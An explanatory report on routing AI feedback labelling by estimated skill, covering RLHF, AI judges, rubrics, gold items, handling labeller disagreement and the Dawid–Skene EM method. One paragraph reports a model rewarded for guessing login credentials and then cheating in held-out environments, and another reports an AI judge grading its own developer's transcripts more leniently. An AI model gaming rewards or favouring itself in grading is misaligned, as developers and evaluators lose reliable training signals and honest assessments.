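# Assigning AI Feedback Tasks to Labellers by Estimated Skill: Methods from Crowdsourcing and Where They Fail

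## How AI feedback is collected and why it matters who judges

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test their models partly on judgements of what the models write. A person or another model reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, or checks one answer against a stated requirement. The person or model judging is called a labeller, and each thing to judge is an item, usually a pair of answers. Labellers include crowd workers who do small paid online tasks, specialists such as doctors and lawyers who judge material in their field, and language models. Their prices differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Skill varies between labellers and also from item to item, so a good judge of Python code may do little better than chance on a question about drug doses.

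### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The standard way to improve a model using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Next, the developer collects preferences and uses them to build a second model that scores answers. Finally, the developer trains the first model to write answers that score well.

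A labeller gives a preference by choosing between two answers that a model has written to a prompt (a question or instruction). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from a public dataset in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its main title with Lambert's book. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The labeller preferred the second answer. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but training usually keeps only which answer won. As Lambert points out, the winning answer may still be wrong, because it only has to be better than the other one.

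The scoring model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

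Labelling mistakes therefore affect the scores. Suppose one answer is better by the same margin in a large set of pairs. If labellers pick the better answer 90% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. If they pick it 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. The better answer still scores higher, but the developer needs many more labels to detect the smaller gap. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer do more damage. If labellers regularly choose the longer answer, more labels only strengthen the reward model's bias towards length. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while data from AI labellers has little noise and a lot of bias.

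In the last step, the model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Liu and colleagues explain that, without a limit, the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty slows the exploitation of wrong scores but doesn't correct them. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the labellers' choices between pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation.

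Wrong rewards can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where they arose. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report on a new model's safety and capabilities, describes how some computer-use environments unintentionally rewarded Claude Mythos 5.1 for guessing login credentials during training. Related cheating then appeared in environments that Anthropic had held back from training. The company audited the whole set of environments and removed the faulty ones from later runs. These wrong rewards came from the environments rather than from anyone's choice between two answers, but a reward model that learned from bad choices exposes training to the same problem.

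### AI judges, marking criteria and gold items

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares a model's outputs. In the simplest setup, the developer gives the judge a prompt and two answers and asks which answer is better. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, ran their judge 32 times on each pair and took the majority verdict. They shuffled the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour one position. On average, 92% of the votes on general helpfulness agreed with the majority, as did 88% of the votes on summaries. These agreement rates measure only consistency, and a judge can make the same mistake in all 32 votes. For instance, language models tend to favour their own answers. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them.

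Written marking criteria, or rubrics, narrow what the judge has to decide. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has ten criteria, including that the answer contains exactly five artefacts, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the language is engaging. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a version in which the AI judge passes or fails each criterion and the reward is the fraction passed, so an answer that meets eight of ten gets 0.8.

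Rubrics shift some of the skilled work from judging answers to writing criteria. A specialist writes the list once, and a cheap judge applies it thousands of times. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small trial with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria on average. The AI judge cost roughly $12 over 50 training steps, and the number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Style and format improved most, while some criteria on content and facts stayed unmet. Writing the material is the slow part. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a project on which several hundred people spent several hours per task writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria.

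Any of these labellers can be wrong. The oldest way to check them is with gold items, whose right answers the developer already knows. The developer mixes these in among the ordinary items and counts how many each labeller gets right. A small number of gold items gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. For a labeller who is right 60% of the time, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), where n is the number of gold items. That is about 11 percentage points with 20 gold items and 5 with 100. Twenty items can identify someone who clicks at random on easy questions, but they can't reliably distinguish a labeller who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time.

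Gold items also need an answer key, which in a difficult field means paying experts to write one. A cheaper variant compares labellers with one another on shared items. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) gave six medical experts 200 answers each to mark, with 15 control items in every set, and dropped one expert whose marks on the controls were out of line with the rest. This procedure can identify a labeller who disagrees with the others, but it can't show whether that labeller was right.

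### Who the labellers are today

Anthropic still uses crowd workers, engaged through outside platforms, for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Chats on which users leave feedback through the thumbs buttons may also enter training, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

The paid work has moved towards the professions. Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a running count of job adverts, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. Recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers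 $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of expert oncologists' labelling time at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours.

Pay is a poor guide to skill, however. In the adverts behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median hourly rate ranges across platforms from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. Part of that spread reflects the countries where platforms hire.

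Simple comparisons cost much less per item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the work lasted about nine months. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference at $1 to more than $10, and that of a preference from an AI judge at less than a cent.

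Banerjee and colleagues studied how such prices affect the finished model. They estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair and $0.01 to $0.02 for a synthetic one, including both writing and judging the answers. A budget of $1,000 therefore buys 769 human-labelled pairs or 50,000 to 100,000 synthetic ones. On helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they tried both. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models they trained. On summaries, it never did. An AI judge scored the finished models, and it may have favoured those trained on data that another AI judge had labelled. The scoring judge agreed with each of two team members on 66% to 78% of comparisons, while the two agreed with each other on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. With 50 comparisons per task, those figures could easily be off by ten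 percentage points. The study also found that one widely used set of human preferences produced much weaker models than another, even after cleaning, so human labels don't guarantee quality.

How often AI judges agree with specialists depends heavily on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The result also depends heavily on how agreement is counted. One judge reached 83% when matching any single expert was enough, but 51% when compared with the majority of experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists a comparison of answer pairs in which the AI judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time and with subject specialists only 64% to 68%. If the specialists were the better judges there, a developer who had checked the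 AI judge against crowd workers would have overrated it.

### What crowdsourcing research set out to do

The methods for managing labellers of uneven skill come largely from an earlier and simpler kind of labelling work. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) describes Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, where a worker might earn a few cents by marking which of 30 images are suitable for children. The work was tedious and badly paid, so even people who tried made errors, and some workers clicked at random to collect the fee. Buyers could set an entrance exam, but this cost money and didn't ensure that workers would keep trying after they passed. Buyers also couldn't easily build a trusted pool, since workers were anonymous and might never return. Most buyers therefore put the same question to several people and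 took a majority vote.

The research problem was to reach a target level of reliability with as few paid answers as possible. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, every question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every worker has a single probability of being right that stays the same on all questions. Work of this kind, together with neighbouring research in machine learning, came to study four decisions:

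1. How skilled is each labeller, when nobody has an answer key? The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979, is the classic starting point.
2. How many labels does an item need?
3. Which labeller should judge it? This choice is routing.
4. When should a machine stop answering and pass the item to a person? This is deferral.

Developers collecting AI feedback can usually identify their labellers and use them again, which makes assigning tasks by estimated skill far more practical than it was on open crowdsourcing markets. But AI feedback also makes this harder, because a specialist's accuracy depends on the field, an AI judge's accuracy depends on the difficulty of the item, and some pairs of answers may have no correct choice.

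### A running example

The worked examples throughout this report use an invented project. A developer has 10,000 pairs of answers to questions in medicine, law and programming, and wants to know which answer in each pair is better. Three kinds of labeller are available. Crowd workers cost $1 per pair and are right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Specialists cost $30 per pair (ten minutes at $180 an hour) and are right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% outside it. An AI judge costs $0.02 per pair and is right 80% of the time overall, with 85% accuracy on the easier four fifths of the pairs and 60% on the hardest fifth.

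| Who judges all 10,000 pairs once | Price per pair | Total cost | Expected right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | $1 | $10,000 | 6,000 |
| Specialists, each in their own field | $30 | $300,000 | 9,000 |
| Specialists, each outside their field | $30 | $300,000 | 6,000 |
| AI judge | $0.02 | $200 | 8,000 |

Replacing the AI judge with well-matched specialists adds 1,000 correct labels for an extra $299,800, or about $300 each. If the three fields were equally large and pairs went to specialists at random, only one pair in three would reach the right profession. The specialists would then label 7,000 pairs correctly, fewer than the 8,000 the AI judge gets right for $200. The AI judge makes 1,200 of its 2,000 mistakes on the 8,000 easier pairs and 800 on the 2,000 hardest, so its error rate is much higher on the hardest pairs (40% versus 15%), although most of its mistakes are on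 the easier ones. In a real project, the developer would have to estimate both the accuracy figures and which pairs belong to the hardest fifth.

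## Deciding whether an item has a right answer

The accuracy figures in the running example, such as 90% for specialists, depend on one answer in every pair being better. For some pairs, neither answer is better, so a more skilled labeller can't help. A developer therefore has to sort the items by whether they have a right answer before routing them.

Some items have an answer that someone can check. If two responses give different maximum doses of a drug, a labeller can look up the correct dose in a reference book. Other items have nothing to look up, but informed people are right about them more often than uninformed ones. For example, a lawyer is more likely than a layperson to be right about whether a court would enforce a clause. On the remaining items, labellers can reasonably want different things. Whether an answer delivers a diagnosis too bluntly depends on the reader, so a labeller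 who prefers plain speech hasn't made a mistake.

A single pair of answers can raise all of these questions, since an answer may give the right dose in the wrong tone. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends asking about each quality separately and collecting each set of judgements in its own way.

Differences in taste are common in real preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that labellers diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They coded samples of these disputes by hand, allowing several causes for each. Length contributed to 38% and 44% of the sampled disputes, and errors in the answers to only 14% and 24%. The coders agreed only moderately on the causes, so these shares are rough. Standard reward models trained on such data favoured one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on agreed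 ones.

Having experts rate an item doesn't guarantee that it has a right answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different clinical priorities, namely safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how the whole profession divides, but if these priorities really conflict, hiring more would show how opinion is split without resolving the disagreement.

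### Three accounts of what annotation is for

Coyne distinguishes three reasons why a developer might follow a labeller's judgement, each of which leads to a different pipeline. Under *extension*, labellers apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under *evidence*, they supply information the developer lacks, about facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have a right to decide because they represent the public, whether or not the developer agrees.

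| Account | Whom to choose | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Developer's gold items, agreement between labellers | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between labellers | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither gold items nor agreement | Share choosing each answer |
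| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither gold items nor agreement | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne places earlier papers from AI labs under different accounts. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a clear case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing labellers. For its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic let crowd workers interpret those two words for themselves. It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this paper under evidence, although letting workers define "harmless" would fit authority about as well. The clearest example of authority is jury learning,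 a 2022 method in which the practitioner chooses which groups of labellers decide a verdict, and in what proportions.

Mixing the accounts can defeat the purpose of both. A developer who wants to learn a community's standards but drops labellers who disagree with the staff will learn the staff's standards instead. Coyne calls the loss of minority preferences "majoritarian collapse" and attributes part of it to this kind of mixing.

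For medication doses, Coyne recommends the evidence account, with labellers who know the facts. For offensiveness, labellers should provide evidence about community standards. Tone can follow the developer's preferences, since it's the developer's product. Contested political questions should be handled under the authority account. A skill score therefore makes sense for doses, and for tone if "skill" means agreement with the developer's policy, but not where the aim is to record how people differ.

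The sorting can go wrong because the wording of a question affects what labellers judge. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. The paper also concludes that no clear set of tasks is free of subjectivity.

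### Answers that record no stable preference

All three accounts assume that labellers have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labellers have none. Survey researchers found the same problem in the 1960s, when people who were asked the same political questions again months later gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. In PRISM, a public set of ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one labeller gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In 17% of 281 comparisons between requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

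They then sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM labeller had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 of them (57%), the content gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, the labeller seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model could look balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings and can't be generalised to all ratings.

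Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the kind of content. They also argue that a richer statistical model would not be enough to handle the noise, because its causes need different remedies: a developer should drop or downweight a rating that does not reflect an actual view, but reword a confusing question.

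Removing the most inconsistent labellers from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the panel stricter, but not necessarily better at judging harm. We don't yet know whether such filtering improves a reward model.

A forced choice can also create a preference where a labeller would accept both answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three answers separately, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer, which picking a single winner would have hidden. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.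 Participants accepted 65% of answers overall, and random acceptance at that rate would produce about 80%, so the 79% isn't evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints.

### How a skill score turns dissent into error

Suppose ten labellers judge 100 items. Forty are borderline questions of tone, such as whether a medical answer is too blunt. On each of these, seven labellers say yes and the same three say no, because the three tolerate more bluntness. The other 60 items have checkable answers, and each labeller is right on 90% of them.

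A skill model without an answer key infers the right answers from the votes. The Dawid–Skene model conventionally scores labellers by how often they match the inferred answer, as *CROWDLAB* (2022) explains. On tone, the inferred answer will be the majority's. Each of the seven labellers in the majority therefore matches on 40 tone items and 54 others and scores 94%, while the three in the minority match only on 54 of the other items and score 54% each. Neither the model nor the common assumption that labellers are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality grows, allows for differences in taste.

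A standard voting weight for a labeller with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives each of the seven a weight of 2.75 and each of the three 0.16, so the three together count for less than any one of the seven.

Giving the three low weights also harms the results on items where they are as accurate as everyone else. Suppose six people, including the three, choose one drug dose and the other four choose another. The six have a combined weight of 8.7 and the four have 11.0, so the model picks the answer of the four. But all ten are right 90% of the time on such items, so if their errors are independent, the odds favour the answer of the six by 81 to 1.

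Estimating skill separately for each kind of item would fix the result on the dose question but worsen the result on the tone question. The three labellers never match the inferred answer on tone, and any accuracy below 50% produces a negative weight, so the model would count their "not too blunt" as evidence that the answer *is* too blunt.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found the same problem in real data. They tested a skill model and two agreement scores on two datasets with known spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. The methods often removed genuine dissenters instead. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two pools, but removing more than the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of labellers generally made spammer identification less accurate. Most spammers resembled everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer,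 though someone who always clicks the most popular option can score well on agreement. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of labellers based on their answers alone.

### Modelling people or groups separately

One approach is to keep the disagreement and model it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that predicts each labeller's answers separately, so that minority views survive training. It also warns that a developer who then weights labellers by how well they fit the majority could exclude minorities even more than a simple vote does. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups labellers by how they agree with one another, which avoids relying on demographic categories that have had mixed results as predictors, according to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025). Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer.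 These models were better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs that labellers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

Such methods need many more labels per item than the usual three to five. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models, one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. On 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, most measures needed 40 to 100 labels per item and 1,000 to 5,000 labels in total to detect the difference. On social media comments, one label per item was often enough, but the total number of labels needed rose from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500 when the simulation accounted for the same people rating whole batches.

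For the running project, 40 crowd labels on each of the 10,000 pairs would cost $400,000, more than having specialists judge every pair once. Labelling a sample of 125 pairs this way would cost $5,000, so it makes sense to start with a sample to find out which kinds of item need 40 labels.

### Testing what a disagreement means

**Do labellers repeat their own answers?** A single round of forced choices can't reveal why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this and show what extra data would help. The developer compares how often two different people disagree with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The gap measures the lasting part of the disagreement. In a large pool that splits 70% to 30%, very different causes produce the same first-round votes:

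| What lies behind the 70–30 split | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes with a 70% chance each time | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| 70% always say yes, 30% always say no | 42% | 0% | 42 points |
| 40% always say yes, 60% have no view and guess | 42% | 30% | 12 points |

A "no preference" button would expose the guessing directly. Reliable results for a single item take many labels. The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per item, plus up to 64 repeat pairs and up to 64 labels with the "no preference" option. A developer can instead pool items of one kind. Asking one crowd worker twice and another once about each of 400 tone items would cost $1,200 and estimate the average gap to within about 3 points (one standard error), provided many workers share the job. The repeats should come late enough that workers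 don't simply remember their answers.

Real labellers often fall between these cases. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different labellers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the changes in their labels may reflect learning. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes scoring labellers by self-consistency to protect minority views, but someone who always clicks the same option, or misreads the instructions in the same way every time, is also perfectly consistent.

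*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measures whether disagreement follows groups by dividing the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. If members agree with one another at 0.45 and with outsiders at 0.30, the index is 1.5. A value near 1 means that the grouping explains little. To check whether chance could produce the result, the developer shuffles the group labels among the labellers many times and recalculates the index each time. If the developer tests many groupings, some will seem to matter by chance, so the significance threshold has to be corrected for the number tested. Even a statistically significant result doesn't prove that the groups differ in values, because they can also differ in knowledge, as nurses and programmers might about a drug dose.

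If disagreement shrinks when people see the evidence, it was probably caused by error or missing information. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts discussed the examples they had labelled differently and agreed on nearly all of them, often because one had missed a contradiction. *Cicero* (2019) found that live discussion between crowd workers raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on a task with right answers. By contrast, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that many labellers who disagreed about hate speech had highlighted largely the same words as their reasons, which suggests different thresholds rather than careless reading.

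People may also give way to a confident colleague, so labellers should answer again privately after the discussion. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) has participants turn the result into a written guideline for similar cases. For the blunt medical answer, the developer could show all ten labellers what the patient had asked for. If the patient wanted a blunt answer and the seven change their minds, those seven had lacked information. If the split remains, the developer should exclude the item from the skill estimates and either apply a stated policy on tone or record the 7–3 split as the result.

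## Estimating each labeller's skill without an answer key

The items that remain after the developer sets aside questions of taste have right answers, but usually nobody has written them down. If the developer knew the answers, they could count each labeller's mistakes, and if they knew the labellers' skills, they could work out the most probable answers. The Dawid–Skene model estimates the answers and the skills together, using only the labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response isn't available.

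### The model

The model has four parts:

- Every item has one true answer, which the developer can't see.
- Each possible answer k is the true one for some share of the items, its class frequency π(k).
- Each labeller j has a confusion matrix Cⱼ. The entry Cⱼ(k, l) is the chance that the labeller answers l when the true answer is k.
- Once the true answer is fixed, labellers make their errors independently of one another.

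A confusion matrix holds more than an accuracy figure. Take an AI judge that leans towards whichever answer comes first:

| | Judge picks the first | Judge picks the second |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 90% | 10% |
| Second answer is better | 30% | 70% |

If each answer is better in half of the comparisons, the judge is right 80% of the time. But its votes for the second answer are stronger evidence than its votes for the first. The judge is three times as likely to vote for the first answer when that answer is better as when it is worse (0.9 against 0.3). For the second answer, the ratio is seven (0.7 against 0.1).

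With labels y₁, y₂ and so on from different labellers, the probability of seeing those labels on one item is

P(y₁, y₂, …) = Σₖ π(k) × C₁(k, y₁) × C₂(k, y₂) × …

The sum is over the possible true answers. The likelihood is the product of this quantity over all items, and the model's estimates are the class frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize it. Labellers needn't judge every item, because the likelihood includes only the labels they gave.

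Many papers use the simpler one-coin model, which gives each labeller a single accuracy p, as Karger and colleagues' model does. With two equally common answers, Bayes' rule becomes a weighted vote. Each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p), which gives the voting weight used earlier, ln(p/(1 − p)). *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives the corresponding weight for a labeller with a full two-answer matrix. It is the sum of the log-odds of being right in each of the two cases, so the leaning judge above has a weight of ln 9 + ln(7/3), or about 3.0. This weight is the total change in log-odds when a labeller's vote switches from one answer to the other, which for a one-coin labeller is 2 ln(p/(1 − p)).

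### The EM algorithm

No formula gives the best estimates directly, so Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018) write out both steps in *Fast Dawid-Skene*.

**E-step.** Using the current skill estimates, calculate the probability q(k) that each item's true answer is k:

q(k) = π(k) × C₁(k, y₁) × C₂(k, y₂) × … / (the same product summed over all possible answers)

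**M-step.** Using those probabilities, re-estimate the class frequencies and the skills:

π(k) = average of q(k) over all items

Cⱼ(k, l) = (sum of q(k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of q(k) over all items that j labelled)

An item with q = 0.8 for the first answer therefore counts as 0.8 of an item whose true answer is the first and 0.2 of an item whose true answer is the second. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Most implementations start with the majority vote as their guess at the answers. Raykar and colleagues use the share of votes instead, so a 2–1 split gives the majority answer an initial probability of two thirds.

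Suppose one specialist from the running project (90% right) and two crowd workers (60% right each) all judge the same items. If their errors are independent, 1,000 items produce these votes on average:

| Votes | Items | Majority right | Specialist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 340 | 324 | 324 |
| Specialist against both crowd workers | 180 | 36 | 144 |
| One crowd worker against the other two | 480 | 432 | 432 |
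| Total | 1,000 | 792 | 900 |

When the specialist disagrees with both crowd workers, her answer is right with probability 144/180 = 0.8. The weights give the same result. Hers is ln 9 = 2.20 and theirs are ln 1.5 = 0.41 each, which leaves 1.39 in her favour, or odds of 4 to 1. The best rule for this panel is therefore to follow the specialist. The crowd workers never change the verdict, but their answers change the probability that it is right, from 80% when both disagree with her to 95% when both agree.

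EM has to reach this result without knowing the accuracies. Measured against the majority vote, the specialist appears 82% accurate and each crowd worker 76%, so the two crowd workers together still outweigh her. But when she disagrees with both of them, the E-step gives her answer a 31% probability of being correct instead of zero, which lowers the crowd workers' estimated accuracy in the next M-step. In a one-coin calculation with the vote counts above, that probability passes 50% after six updates of the skill estimates. Her estimated accuracy, which had fallen to 77%, then needs roughly another 200 updates to reach 88%. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" method, and a developer who stopped this run early would badly underestimate the specialist's accuracy.

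EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can settle on a local optimum, a set of estimates that no small change improves even though a better set exists. The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

The same panel shows how EM can stop at a poor solution. Sinha and colleagues speed EM up by choosing one answer per item after each E-step instead of keeping probabilities. On standard datasets, this was up to 7.84 times faster, with similar accuracy. With the specialist and two crowd workers, however, this version would never change the majority-vote answers. After the first round, the two crowd workers together still outweigh the specialist, so no answer changes and the algorithm stops with 79% of the labels right instead of 90%.

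EM can also produce extreme estimates for labellers who have judged few items. If a labeller has judged five items and matched the inferred answer each time, EM may estimate their accuracy at exactly 100%. Their vote then has infinite weight, so it determines the inferred answers in the next round and they score 100% again. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prevent this by keeping every estimate a small distance from 0 and 1. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, add a prior worth about eight imaginary labels per true answer, 60% of them right. The labeller with five out of five then gets (5 + 4.8)/(5 + 8), or about 75%. They also describe a hierarchical version, which estimates how skill varies across the whole pool and pulls the estimates for labellers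 with little data towards the pool's average.

### Recovering skill from agreement

When there are only two possible answers, we can see more directly where the skill estimates come from. If one answer is coded as +1 and the other as −1, the product of two labellers' answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The average product for labellers 1 and 2, written c₁₂, is therefore their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate.

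A labeller's answer equals the truth multiplied by +1 if they are right and by −1 if they are wrong. When two answers are multiplied together, the truth appears twice and cancels out, since both (+1)² and (−1)² equal 1. What remains depends only on who was right. For a labeller with accuracy p, the average of that sign is 2p − 1, so with independent errors

c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The developer can observe c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃, and these three numbers determine the three accuracies:

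(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

In the example, the specialist agrees with each crowd worker 58% of the time, so c₁₂ = c₁₃ = 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. The crowd workers agree with each other 52% of the time, so c₂₃ = 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. The formula gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9. The same calculation for the first crowd worker gives (2p₂ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.04, so p₂ = 0.6, and p₃ is the same by symmetry. The developer has recovered all three skills without an answer key, even though the agreement rates differ by only six percentage points.

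The derivation also shows what the data must provide before skill can be identified at all.

Two labellers aren't enough to estimate skill from agreement alone. An agreement rate of 58% fits a pair with accuracies of 90% and 60%, but also a pair who are both 70% accurate. If the model gives each labeller a full confusion matrix and there are two possible answers, three labellers are just enough. Their votes can form eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns (two error rates per labeller and one class frequency).

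Each of the three labellers has to judge some of the same pairs of answers as each of the other two. If each pair goes to only one labeller, there is no agreement to measure.

**Better than chance on average.** The formula gives only the square of 2p − 1. Accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% therefore fit the data as well as 10%, 40% and 40% with every inferred answer reversed, so the developer has to assume that the pool is right more often than wrong. Individuals may still be worse than chance, and a model that detects this will reverse their votes. But none of the three can be at exactly 50%, because anyone who guesses has a c of zero with everyone else.

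**Independent errors.** If two labellers tend to make the same mistakes, the model treats their extra agreement as evidence of skill.

Estimating the skill of AI judges requires the same assumptions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a class frequency and one confusion matrix per judge to the verdicts of a panel of language models. It then uses the majority vote to choose between the estimated answers and their reverse.

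### Better starting points and known guarantees

The agreement formula is also a good way to start EM. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use it this way for the one-coin model in *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014). To estimate one labeller's accuracy, they choose the two other labellers whose answers are most strongly related to each other, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero. If the estimated accuracies average below chance, they flip every estimate. They then run EM from these estimates.

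For full confusion matrices, pairwise agreement doesn't carry enough information, and they use a spectral method, so called because it relies on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of tables computed from the data. It works in stages:

1. Split the labellers at random into three groups and average the answers within each group.
2. Tabulate how often the groups' answers occur together, two groups at a time and then all three at once.
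3. Decompose these tables to recover the class frequencies and each group's average confusion matrix.
4. Compare each labeller's answers with those of another group to get that labeller's own matrix.
5. Use these matrices to start EM.

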